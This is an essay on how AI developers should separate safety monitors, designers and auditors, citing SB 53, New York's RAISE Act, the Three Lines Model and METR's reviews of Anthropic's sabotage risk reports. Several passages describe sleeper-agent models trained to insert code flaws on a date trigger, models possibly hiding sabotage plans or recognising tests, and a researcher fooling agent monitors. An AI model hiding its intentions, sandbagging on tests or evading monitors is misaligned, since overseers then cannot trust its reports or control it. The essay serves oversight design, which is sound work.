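California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe the company's internal governance practices for making sure that staff carry it out, and how the company reviews its safety measures when deciding whether to release a model. The law does not specify who does the reviewing, and it requires neither an internal audit function nor a board committee.

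SB 53 can still make a separation of roles binding once a company has chosen it. If a developer's framework states that its auditors are independent of its monitors, the developer must keep them independent or publish a revised framework that explains the change. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that never promises separation avoids this risk, which gives cautious companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

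The law also gives directors information from outside the normal reporting lines. Large developers must let certain employees report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. Like Anthropic's own reporting rules, this helps only when an employee has noticed the problem.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's approach closely. Like California's law, it requires developers to describe their internal governance practices but lets them choose those practices. Repeat violations carry higher penalties, up to 3 million dollars. Both states address outside assessment mainly by requiring developers to disclose how they use it.

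### Roles and separations in each text

| Text | Roles named | Separations required | Combinations left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 8.1 (voluntary; one way to show compliance with the AI Act) | Oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, assurance | For the safe harbour, a large developer's monitoring executive must not run research or product development | Monitoring with assurance, though the structure of the measure counts against it; assurance with oversight; one overseer for all risks |
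| White House accord (voluntary; possible FTC action over broken promises) | Teams that operate controls, internal team, outside auditor or evaluator, board committee | The outside auditor and the board committee must be independent | Monitoring with internal audit; checking with repair, on the broader reading |
| California's SB 53 (binding since January 2026) | None for monitoring or audit; officers and directors receive employees' reports | None between monitoring and audit, unless the developer's own framework promises one | Any combination that the framework permits |
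| New York's RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | None for monitoring or audit | None between monitoring and audit, unless the developer's own framework promises one | Any combination that the framework permits |

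## How separate must the monitors be from the people who design the measures?

Monitors should choose their own tests and report to a different manager from the designers, but they need the designers' help to understand what they are testing. The EU rule separating monitoring from research and product work covers only the executive in charge, so a developer can decide how separate the two teams are below that level.

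### How closeness to the design distorts checking

The people who designed the classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons listed the ways somebody might ask for such help, and trained the classifier to catch them. If they also write the test, they will work from much the same list. A disguise that never occurred to them, such as splitting one request over several messages, will then be missing from both the training data and the test. Even if the designers are honest and work very hard, an outsider with a different list would find failures that they would miss.

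Designers also have to interpret unclear results. Suppose the classifier clearly lets through 30 of the 1,000 requests in a test. In another 25 cases, it blocks the original request but passes a milder rewording, which gets a partly useful answer. The designers may count those 25 as successes because the answers left out the hardest step in making the pathogen. That gives a miss rate of 3 per cent. A stricter grader who counts them as misses gets 5.5 per cent, which is over the 5 per cent limit in the developer's framework. Both gradings are defensible, but the designers expect their classifier to work, so the first looks more natural to them.

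A result above the limit means retraining the classifier and perhaps postponing the release. The designers do the extra work and explain any delay to the head of product, while any harm from a missed request falls on other people. They therefore have much more reason to look for mistakes in a bad result than in a good one. Suppose the true miss rate is 5.5 per cent and each test uses 1,000 fresh requests. Roughly one test in four will come out at or under the limit by chance. If the team repeats every failed test once, in case something went wrong, and keeps the second result, its chance of a pass rises to almost one in two.

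Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how strong these effects are inside AI developers. But none of them requires dishonesty, so a company can't rule them out by hiring honest engineers.

### What distance costs

The people who designed a measure usually know best how it can fail. An engineer may remember, for example, that the team relaxed a classifier for questions about one family of viruses after vaccine researchers complained. A monitor from another department could take months to discover this, or never think to look. Such a monitor also relies on the designers to provide logs and explain them, and designers who feel under attack can be slow to answer.

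Schuett cites work by Stoel and colleagues, who found that good IT audits depend on the auditors' technical competence and on good relationships with their clients. For internal auditors, the clients are the teams they audit. He also notes a limitation of internal audit, which is that its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work. Even a formally independent auditor would probably miss a bad test set if they didn't understand machine learning.

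Using outside monitors also increases the security risk. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare auditors on the company's staff with auditors from an outside firm. Auditors who can see technical material such as code and logs give better assurance, but each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. In-house auditors reduce that risk but raise more doubts about independence. They favour a mixture, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and different people get different levels of access.

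### What to check when a team claims to be independent

A company can call a team independent without giving it much independence. The claim becomes testable once it is split into parts.

A simple test of separation is to find the lowest manager whom the monitors and the designers share. If that is the head of the classifier team, that person can settle any dispute in the designers' favour before anyone else hears of it. A dispute has to go much higher to be settled if the only manager they share is the chief executive. NASA's technical authorities, for example, are engineers who can challenge a project without answering to its manager.

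Monitors need staff time and computing power to run tests, and someone can usually cut both in the middle of a year. It matters whether that person also runs the release schedule. A bonus that depends on launching on time creates the same conflict of interest, because the monitor then wants the measures to pass as much as the designers do.

An executive can get rid of inconvenient monitors without firing anyone, by merging their team into another. Goryachev (2026), a blogger writing about the disputed report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, observes that a single reorganisation memo can dissolve a team that took years to build. A company could guard against this by requiring the board's consent before anyone removes the head of monitoring or breaks up the team.

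**Access to raw data.** Gomez and colleagues sort the information auditors might see into four kinds: structural (such as policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and the design of controls), operational (interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, code and test results). A monitor who sees only the first two kinds learns mainly what the company meant to do. It also matters who extracts the data, because designers who choose which 500 conversations the monitors read could leave out those in which their measures failed.

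Monitors should have the right to choose what to test. If they can only repeat the designers' tests, they will miss what the designers missed, even if they have their own budget and report to the chief executive. Of all the parts of independence, this right most directly affects whether anyone finds the split-up requests. It should include the right to test without notice, since designers who know the date can prepare for it.

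**Time since working on the measure.** An engineer who moves from the classifier team to the monitoring team still has loyalties to the old team. Standard 2.2 of the IIA's 2024 Global Internal Audit Standards presumes that internal auditors' objectivity is impaired if they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An engineer who left the classifier team in March 2026 should therefore not audit the classifier before March 2027, but could audit a sandbox that someone else built.

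The twelve-month rule applies to internal auditors who follow the IIA's standards. A developer could also adopt it for second-line monitors, whom it does not bind, but it would fit AI work imperfectly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so three generations may pass in twelve months. By then the engineer may care much less about defending the old classifier, but their ideas about how attackers behave could be just as narrow, and the test set may still reflect them. The rule also excludes people who may be hard to replace, because few people know both pathogens and classifiers. For monitoring, a developer could sensibly adapt the rule to let recent designers explain the measure and suggest attacks, but not grade the results.

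For the classifier, the monitors work for a different executive from the designers, write their own test requests, pull their own logs and grade by rules they set before the test. They also meet the designers every week. This arrangement doesn't require a separate building or an outside firm, and a company with a few hundred staff could afford it. Formal arrangements can still fail in practice. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture even an internal audit function, and monitors inside the management chain have less protection than internal auditors.

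### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the leader of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team said one of the team's core responsibilities was to provide the internal criticism executives receive before deciding on a release. Other staff run the evaluations and build the safety measures, and the team then looks for problems in their work.

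The team's leader called it a "second line of defense", which is also its place in the Three Lines Model. Public descriptions of the team do not specify who sets its budget or who could dismiss its leader.

The team also does its own research. It builds "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. In one project, on "sleeper agents", researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt set the date in the following year. Further safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

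Reviewers can use model organisms to check a developer's claims. If Anthropic claims that its tests would expose a dangerous model, the team can run them on a model it knows to be dangerous. The research also keeps the reviewers' technical skills current, which partly makes up for the knowledge they lose by working apart from the designers. But a team that builds a model organism and then judges how much a test on it proves is partly reviewing its own work.

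### Two reviews of the same sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4, then a few months old, was very low but not completely negligible. The report was practice for ones that Anthropic expected to need for more capable models. Anthropic published it with an internal review, by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger for the Stress-Testing team, and an external review by METR. The same safety argument rarely receives both kinds of review.

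The internal reviewers had easier access to information than METR, which had to ask for it. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the exercise, the internal reviewers had all the information that the report's authors had, checked the facts and redid much of the analysis themselves. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what METR received, including the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests and answers to written questions. To check for misrepresentations, METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it managed to interview only one, whose account broadly matched those answers. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor.

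Neither review changed the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues write that both accepted the stated level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide a plan for complex sabotage, partly because the plan would show up in its written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. METR's main objection was that a model might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct and write nothing revealing. METR also suspected that Opus 4 could recognise some tests as tests without reasoning about it, and thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out. These doubts slightly reduced METR's confidence.

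METR's questions did lead Anthropic to correct a factual error. Reading a model's reasoning is a useful check only if training has not taught the model to keep bad plans out of it. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out and still act on them. METR therefore gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, several of which concerned such training. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic (2025) attributed the error to "internal miscommunications" found only because of METR's questions, and added that METR's work had accelerated changes in its training practices.

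This is the best evidence in the case for separating the monitors from the designers. The Stress-Testing team had the same information as the authors and apparently shared their mistaken belief. People inside a company share assumptions about how it trains its models, and may not think to ask about them. Still, this is only one error, and METR may have found it because it used a checklist, which an internal team could copy. METR also could not have found the answer alone, because Anthropic's staff had to search the company's records.

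METR's agreement that the risk was low is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rested largely on Opus 4 not being capable enough to carry out complex sabotage. A strict reviewer and a lenient one would reach the same verdict on a model that limited. Their difference in strictness would matter most for a model close to being capable of such sabotage.

METR was not completely detached either. A few of its staff had commented informally on early drafts. METR had also seen the internal review before it finished its own, so the two reviews are not fully independent. It considered testing Anthropic's monitors with its own examples of AI misbehaviour, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect. That was probably the right decision, but METR relied on the company under review for the explanation.

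| Part of independence | Stress-Testing team, 2025 | METR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Inside Anthropic; its reviews inform executives' decisions | Separate organisation; Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and changed nothing |
| Budget and pay | Anthropic's employees; who sets the budget is not stated | No financial relationship with Anthropic |
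| Appointment and dismissal | Not stated | Anthropic invited the review |
| Access to data | The same information as the report's authors | Unredacted report, plus internal material on request; one employee interview |
| Choice of tests | Did its own analysis of many results | Chose its own questions; ran no test of the monitors |
| Earlier involvement | Not stated | A few staff had commented on early drafts |

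### Reviews in 2026

Another problem with the 2025 exercise was that Anthropic and METR both revised their texts as they went along, so METR ended up judging a report that its own advice had improved. An early version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. In 2026, METR dealt with this by publishing two reviews of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version it first received and one of a revised version. METR (2026) recommends the first review to readers. METR took the same approach to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, where METR (2026) reviewed the section on whether models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

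METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though with less confidence than before. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests, and METR marked its view of that claim as "Uncertain". METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do unaided. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR did not trust to catch a dangerous new ability. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release would not have that evidence.

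METR's access again affected its assessment. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological flaws, and that the model was probably less capable at the task than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that score and slightly more worried about undetected errors in the other experiments. Anthropic also kept its internal reviewers involved. It gave the Stress-Testing team the redacted parts of the February Risk Report and planned to ask internal and external reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

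METR also gained some freedom to publish. The companies that participated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the text. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements but adds that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### When a model does the monitoring

No team can read millions of conversations a day, so monitors often rely on a model to flag suspicious ones. If the people who designed the safety classifier also built that model, a monitoring team with its own executive and budget is still exposed to their errors, because it will see only what they thought worth flagging.

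A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter:

share missed by both = share the classifier misses × share of those misses that the monitoring model also misses

Suppose the classifier misses 10 per cent of dangerous requests. If the monitoring model fails for unrelated reasons and overlooks 10 per cent of what reaches it, only 1 per cent of dangerous requests get past both. But if the designers trained both models on the same examples, both will probably struggle with the same disguised requests. If the monitoring model overlooks 80 per cent of the classifier's misses, 8 per cent of dangerous requests get past both, and the second model has added little. A team that assumes the errors are unrelated will then report a combined miss rate of 1 per cent, one-eighth of the true rate.

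The same difficulty arises when a company uses one of its models to judge another. In 2025 Anthropic used Claude models to run or score some of its tests of Claude, and to check some code changes that staff proposed. It trusted the models that scored the tests mainly because of dozens of hours of human review. That is a reasonable check, provided the reviewers also look at cases the model did not flag.

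Using a model from another developer can reduce the overlap, although two developers may train on similar data. A more direct remedy is to have people outside the design team attack the monitoring model. In its 2025 review, METR recommended testing Anthropic's monitors on model organisms or on incidents that people had found. METR (2026) later placed a researcher inside Anthropic for weeks. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors on Anthropic's AI agents with modest effort, though monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

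## Can the body that monitors also audit and supervise?

Monitors who work apart from the designers can still make mistakes, such as writing a test set that is too easy or relying on a monitoring model that a determined researcher can fool. Somebody has to look for these faults. A developer could ask the monitors to do it themselves or appoint separate auditors who can order repairs. These arrangements cause different problems, and a company can have either without the other.

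In the biological weapons classifier example, a team that vouches for its own weekly test is auditing its own monitoring. Suppose instead that separate auditors find that the test set lacks disguised requests, order the engineers to add 200 of them, and then approve the release. At the next audit, they must judge their own decisions that 200 was enough and that the model was ready.

### Why a board might want two reports

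In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) argues for separating risk management from audit because directors would then receive two reports, one from the head of risk and one from the head of audit on how far to trust the first. His organisation chart for an AI company assigns these jobs to a chief risk officer and a chief audit executive, and the board has both a risk committee and an audit committee.

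A second report is only useful to directors if it could have contradicted the first. Suppose that four in five of the risk figures a board receives are sound. A separate auditor approves 95 per cent of the sound figures and 30 per cent of the unsound ones. When this auditor approves a figure, the chance that it is sound rises from 80 per cent to about 93 per cent:

(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30) ≈ 0.93

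A team that audits its own figures might approve 90 per cent of the unsound ones, because it would already have corrected any fault it could see. Its approval would then raise the chance that the figures are sound only from 80 to 81 per cent, so the directors would learn almost nothing from the second document.

Schuett illustrates the board's difficulty with OpenAI's 2023 crisis, when directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of them then had to resign. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information and lied to them. Schuett warns that many details are not public and that nobody can tell whether an internal audit function would have changed the outcome. The episode is weak evidence for internal audit, since the dispute was not mainly about risk figures. But it does show that a board's options can be drastic when it stops trusting its main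 source of information.

A separate audit function could also receive complaints from staff. An engineer who believes the monitors have hidden a bad result is unlikely to report it to the head of monitoring. If the head of monitoring also runs audit, the engineer has to find someone else to tell.

A combined body also has no good reporting line. Monitors normally report to management so that they can raise problems while managers can still act on them. If the combined body reports to the chief executive, its audits are no longer independent, but if it reports only to the directors, its monitors lose their part in daily decisions. The company could have the body's head report to both, but that person would then answer to the chief executive for the 3 per cent figure and to the directors for whether it was right.

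Few developers had promised this kind of separation by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve published frameworks on internal audit, and seven got zero. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent, for committing to "independent internal audit". Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 each got 25 per cent for less specific promises of independent review.

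The case for separation rests more on reasoning than on data. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the Three Lines Model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit itself, including a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. This finding is encouraging, but an audit might reassure managers without reducing the actual risk.

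### Why a developer might want one body

The strongest practical reason to combine the roles is a shortage of qualified people. Schuett notes that few candidates know both AI and internal audit. He suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing, but either will take time. If a developer has only six employees who can judge a test set for biological weapons requests, and it makes four of them monitors and two auditors, the monitors lose a third of that expertise. The two auditors may also have nobody to ask when they disagree about a pathogen.

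A separate audit also takes staff away from safety and engineering work. Gomez and colleagues list the interviews, document requests, walkthroughs and tracking of repairs that more frequent audits would require. The monitors already have the classifier's logs and know which engineer to ask about them. In a combined body, the audit could use the data they collect each week, and an auditor could start work the same day. Formal audits often take several weeks, and even the "rapid assurance" reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight.

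Having two teams also means that a check may be missed because each team leaves it to the other. Schuett reports a common criticism of the Three Lines Model, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The monitors may assume that the auditors will examine the test set, while the auditors assume that the monitors did so when they wrote it. Each team may also fail to notice that it sees only what another team has chosen to show it. With a single body, the directors at least know who is responsible for a failure.

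A separate audit team that knows the paperwork but not the technology may miss problems. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017. Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures, but it had failed to patch known vulnerabilities. An auditor who works beside the monitors would be more likely to look at the systems themselves.

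Schuett concedes that internal audit slows work down and that senior managers can capture it. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the risk assessments. Fixing the methods and repeating the work could have taken weeks or months more. He argues that such a delay can be good for society and even for the company, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

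A combined body would cause less friction because it would request each log only once. Friction would also fall because there would be no separate auditor to object, but that isn't a real saving. The risk that executives could capture a separate auditor is also a poor argument for a merger. If they can put pressure on a formally independent head of audit, they can put at least as much on someone who also works for them as head of monitoring.

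### Sharing work without merging

Most of the savings do not require a merger. Auditors can use the monitors' logs, hold joint interviews with them and schedule their visits around a release. Corporate governance specialists call this coordination "combined assurance", a confusing name because the teams usually stay separate. The IIA's *Combined Assurance* (2015) distinguishes joint planning and reporting, aligning the activities of separate functions, and merging internal audit with functions that support management, which is the only one of the three that produces a combined body.

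Coordination is meant to prevent gaps that no team covers and "assurance fatigue", in which directors receive so many reports that they stop taking them in. The IIA's standards require the head of audit to coordinate with other assurance providers and to consider relying on their work. For AI developers, Schuett recommends that all these providers use the same terms, threat models and thresholds, share information about their tests, and submit integrated reports where appropriate.

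The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* reports a survey of more than 3,000 internal audit and risk professionals, mostly outside AI, from September to November 2025. Nine in ten reported some benefit from coordination between the second and third lines, most often better coverage of risks or less duplicated work. But where the company had a separate risk function, only 8 to 13 per cent, depending on the activity, said it carried out work such as assessing risks jointly with internal audit. Most commonly, the two functions worked separately and shared information or results. The survey collected opinions and did not measure how many faults each arrangement missed. Still, the responses suggest that companies can get much of the benefit without merging the teams.

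Integrated reports are the riskiest part of coordination. The IIA's *Combined Assurance* counts "one message" to executives and the board as an advantage because it is easier to take in. That is true when the teams agree. But if the monitors report a miss rate of 3 per cent and the auditors believe it is closer to 10, a single message might read "3 per cent, subject to some limitations in the method". The directors would not learn that the true rate may be twice the limit in the developer's framework, which is what they most need to know. An integrated report can avoid this by giving both figures and explaining why they differ.

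### How good would a combined body have to be?

A developer that merges its monitors and auditors gives up a second check in the hope of improving the first. One can roughly estimate how much the first would have to improve to make up for the loss.

Let m1 be the chance that the monitors miss a flaw and m2 the chance that the auditors miss it. Let r be the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, knowing that the monitors missed a flaw does not help you guess whether the auditors did. With equal miss rates, an r of 1 means that they always miss the same flaws. The chance that both miss a flaw is:

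m1 × m2 + r × √(m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2))

If two teams each miss 20 per cent of flaws and their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given flaw is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If shared blind spots give their misses a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12.

| Correlation between misses | Flaws that both teams miss | Share of the monitors' misses that the auditors also miss |
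|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

If two separate teams each miss 20 per cent of flaws, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, a combined body that makes one check must miss less than 12 per cent to do better. That is a cut of more than two-fifths from each team's rate. It might be possible if the teams miss flaws because they are short of people. It is much less likely if the cause is that nobody at the company has thought of splitting a dangerous request over several messages, since merging the teams would not give them the idea.

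Nobody seems to have measured this correlation inside an AI developer. METR found an error in Anthropic's sabotage report that the internal reviewers had missed, which suggests that r is well above zero even for separate teams. One case is not enough to estimate r, but it shows why moving auditors to another department is not enough to make their misses independent.

The formula also shows that an auditor with a different point of view can be more useful than a better-informed one. Suppose an auditor who knows the company less well misses 40 per cent of flaws, but the correlation with the monitors' misses is only 0.1. About 10 per cent of flaws would then escape both the auditor and the monitors, compared with 12 per cent if the auditor were the insider, who misses 20 per cent at a correlation of 0.5. This advantage is limited, because even with no correlation, an auditor who misses 60 per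 cent would only match the insider.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Finding a flaw is not the same as reporting it. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the auditors catch 8 per cent of all flaws after the monitors have missed them. If a joint head of monitoring and audit holds back a quarter of those findings, the share that never reaches the board rises from 12 to 14 per cent.
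- A second check can make people careless about the first. Some respondents to the IIA survey described an attitude of "audit will catch it". If the monitors' miss rate rises from 20 to 30 per cent for this reason, both teams miss about 15 per cent.
- Merging saves money, which a developer could spend on more tests or better experts.
- A flaw that the auditors find eight weeks after release may already have done harm. The calculation counts it as caught.
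- Two teams will raise more false alarms than one, and each false alarm may delay a release.
- All flaws count equally. In practice, one flaw in a biological weapons classifier may matter more than twenty in a filter for rude language.

Some of these omissions favour a merger and others count against it, so the 12 per cent is not a standard for judging real teams. It is useful mainly because it puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to merge its teams. That company should be able to explain why the merged team would catch flaws that both of the old ones missed.

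### When the auditors can also give orders

An argument for giving auditors authority over releases and repairs is that recommendations are slow and managers can ignore them. Suppose the auditors discover on a Friday that the test set is unsound, when the release is due on Monday and the board committee does not meet for three weeks. If the auditors could stop the release, they might prevent serious harm.

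Once auditors have approved a release, evidence that the model was not ready is also evidence that they made a mistake, so they have a reason to interpret it in the model's favor. If they blocked the release, they have a reason to keep finding the model dangerous. Engineers who need the auditors' approval will also ask in advance what would satisfy them, and auditors who answer in detail will end up helping to design the safety measures. Respondents to the IIA survey named designing and implementing controls among the duties that threaten auditors' independence.

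Auditors can compromise their independence without holding a formal management role. According to guidance in the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), independence may suffer when internal audit gives assurance in an area where the head of internal audit can "exert significant influence". An auditor who can order a new test set has this kind of influence, even if no engineer reports to them.

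Auditors can still put a lot of pressure on managers without giving orders. The IIA's 2016 guide *Internal Audit and the Second Line of Defense*, which the institute now labels a historical reference, reproduces the standards of the time. These required the head of audit to check that managers had carried out agreed actions, or that senior management had accepted the risk of not acting. A head of audit who thought the company had accepted too much risk had to discuss it with senior management, and take it to the board if that did not resolve the matter.

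Some respondents to the 2025 survey named "management follow-up" as a threat to independence, although those standards made following up part of the auditors' job. The respondents probably meant that auditors had begun to manage the repairs. For example, auditors are following up when they confirm that the test set now includes disguised requests, but they are managing the repair if they decide that it should include 200 such requests, choose the engineer and set the deadline.

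If a developer wants somebody inside the company to have the power to stop a release at short notice, the monitors are a better choice than the auditors. The monitors are already part of management's decision process, and separate auditors can later examine whether they used the power well. Auditors could have a more limited power, such as a right to convene the board committee within two days, and the committee would decide whether to delay the release. The auditors might still want to be proved right, but they would not be reviewing their own decision.

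Taking over the board committee's job would be a bigger step. The committee decides how much risk is acceptable and can support the removal of the head of audit. If an internal body took over those powers, it would in effect supervise itself, and the directors would have to take the powers back before they could correct it.

### What the Institute of Internal Auditors allows

Standard 7.1 of the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* allows a head of audit to take on other jobs under certain conditions. If the additional role is ongoing, the head of audit must record the duties and the safeguards in the internal audit charter, the document in which the board sets out the audit function's authority. If the extra duties are themselves subject to audit, the company must also get assurance about them in another way. The standard's example is a competent external provider that reports independently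 to the board.

If the role is temporary, an independent third party must provide the assurance while the role lasts and for 12 months afterwards, and the head of audit must have a plan to hand the duties over to management. The board should acknowledge the damage to independence when it approves the additional role.

Standard 2.2 also requires somebody outside internal audit to oversee any assurance on a function that the head of audit runs. This seems to let internal auditors do some of the work under an outsider's supervision, but the head of audit cannot run the weekly classifier test and then be the only person to vouch for it. So these standards allow a combined body, but its audit of its own monitoring needs outside oversight.

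The standards apply to people and functions that provide internal audit services, and developers have no general legal duty to follow them. A company could therefore call its combined body an "internal assurance team" and ignore the conditions. Directors could prevent this by writing the standards into the team's charter.

Combining roles is already common elsewhere. In the IIA survey, 32 per cent of respondents said that their head of audit had some second-line duties. Among those, 57 per cent named company-wide risk management and only 12 per cent named cybersecurity, which is probably the closest equivalent to the technical monitoring of AI models. Eighty per cent of all respondents said that no shared responsibilities in their organisation threatened internal audit's independence. This offers limited reassurance, because many of them worked at companies where the head of audit had no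 second-line duties, and respondents were largely judging arrangements in which they worked.

### Do the safeguards work?

The simplest safeguard is to have one group in the combined body run the classifier test and another group, which has never worked on the test, do the audit. That way, no one reviews their own work, and someone new examines the test set. But both groups still have the same head, who decides their budgets and promotions. The merger was attractive because it needed fewer experts, and using separate groups gives up much of that advantage.

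*Risk management and internal audit*, a position paper from Britain's Chartered IIA, calls for companies with a joint head of audit and risk to have some mechanism that gives the audit committee and senior management separate, clear and objective messages from each team. At an AI developer, the lead auditor could attend committee meetings and present findings without the joint head's approval, which would make it harder for the head to suppress a finding. The head could still cut the audit team's staff before it found anything, so the board would also need to approve the team's budget and the lead auditor's pay and dismissal. With all these protections in place, the two teams would share little more than a name.

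Having an outsider audit the monitoring addresses self-review most directly, because someone else judges the work. It only helps if the outsider reports directly to the board, not through the head of the combined body, and did not help build what it is checking. A consultancy that wrote the developer's test set last year, for example, would have the same blind spots as the monitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes restrictions on the other services that audit firms may provide, and disclosure of any financial or advisory ties. Outside auditors also have problems, particularly with access and payment.

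Time limits are useful when a company needs a monitoring team urgently. The IIA says auditors may take on extra duties for reasons such as a new rule that creates an immediate need for controls. The companies that signed the White House accord are in a similar position. A time limit must come with an end date and a successor to take over the monitoring, or the temporary arrangement will tend to become permanent. The arrangement also saves less money than it appears to. If auditors ran the monitoring until June 2027, the developer would need outside assurance on it until June 2028.

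Automation makes the boundary between monitoring and auditing harder to maintain. In continuous auditing, software collects evidence and tests controls all the time, so engineers have fewer requests to answer. A program that checks the classifier's logs every hour does much the same job as the monitors. Gomez and colleagues mention the danger of an "infinite regress", because the audit tools need oversight too. A developer can't keep adding checkers forever, but it can ensure that the people who run the hourly program are not the only ones who decide whether it works.

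### One flawed test set under four designs

The designs are easiest to compare by applying each to the same flaw. Suppose again that the classifier's test set contains only plainly worded requests, so the weekly report shows a miss rate of 3 per cent. The true rate is 10 per cent, and the developer's limit is 5 per cent.

| Design | How the flaw might come to light | What might keep it from the board | Cost |
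|---|---|---|---|
| Fully combined body | A member of the team questions the test set that the team wrote | Nobody else looks, and the team's own audit confirms the 3 per cent | Lowest: one team and one set of access rights |
| One body with two walled-off teams | The audit team reads real conversations and finds disguised requests | The joint head, who has already reported 3 per cent, narrows the audit or softens the finding | Two sets of experts, but shared data and management |
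| Two bodies under one board committee | The auditors obtain the logs and find disguised requests | The logs arrive late, or the auditors know too little biology to recognise the requests | Two heads, two budgets and more requests for engineers |
| Combined body audited from outside | The outside auditor compares the test set with real traffic | The flaw appears between audits, or the auditor sees too little of the traffic | An outside fee and a greater security risk |

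The fully combined body does worst on this flaw, because the only people checking for flaws are the ones who failed to think of disguised requests. It would do better on a flaw that its team can easily see. If a software update stopped half of the test requests from running, the monitors might notice and repair it within a day, while an auditor at a separate body was still waiting for access.

In the walled-off design, once the audit team has found the disguised requests, the joint head could delay the finding until after the release by asking for a larger sample, which would sound reasonable. A direct line from the lead auditor to the committee removes most of that danger, provided the lead auditor dares to use it.

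A disagreement between the two bodies is most likely to reach people who can act on it if both report to one committee. The same directors then hear "3 per cent" from the head of risk and "unsound" from the head of audit, and can ask both to explain. If the board has separate risk and audit committees, as in Schuett's chart, the risk committee might hear only the figure and the audit committee only the criticism. A joint meeting would solve that. If the directors still can't tell which expert is right, they could commission an outside test.

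A combined body with an outside auditor is good at catching assumptions that everybody inside the company shares, but it can miss flaws that arise between audits. If the auditor visits every March and the monitors introduce a flaw when they replace the test set in April, the flaw could last for eleven months. During that time, the arrangement works just like a fully combined body. The developer could shorten the gap by calling the auditor back whenever the test set changes or it releases a major model.

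For a large developer, two bodies under one committee seem the best of the four designs, as long as the auditors can use the monitors' data and have the technical expertise to understand it. The walled-off design can be nearly as good if the board, not the joint head, controls the audit team's budget and its lead auditor's job. A fully combined body would be hard to justify at a company that can afford thousands of staff.

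### Small developers

A developer with 60 employees may have only three people who understand its safety measures. Splitting them between two departments would leave neither able to do its job. In its 2016 guide, the IIA accepts that some organisations are too small for separate functions, and advises those that combine duties to consider separating them later. The EU Code of Practice makes a similar allowance for smaller firms. Small audit teams are also common in other fields, with 42 per cent of respondents to the IIA survey working in organisations with five or fewer internal auditors.

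A company with few employees could still release a model that helps people make biological weapons, so headcount is not a good measure of danger. According to the 2016 guide, companies also combine the roles because management and the board do not think the risk justifies separate ones. A small developer with a dangerous model cannot use that reason, even if it lacks the staff for separate roles.

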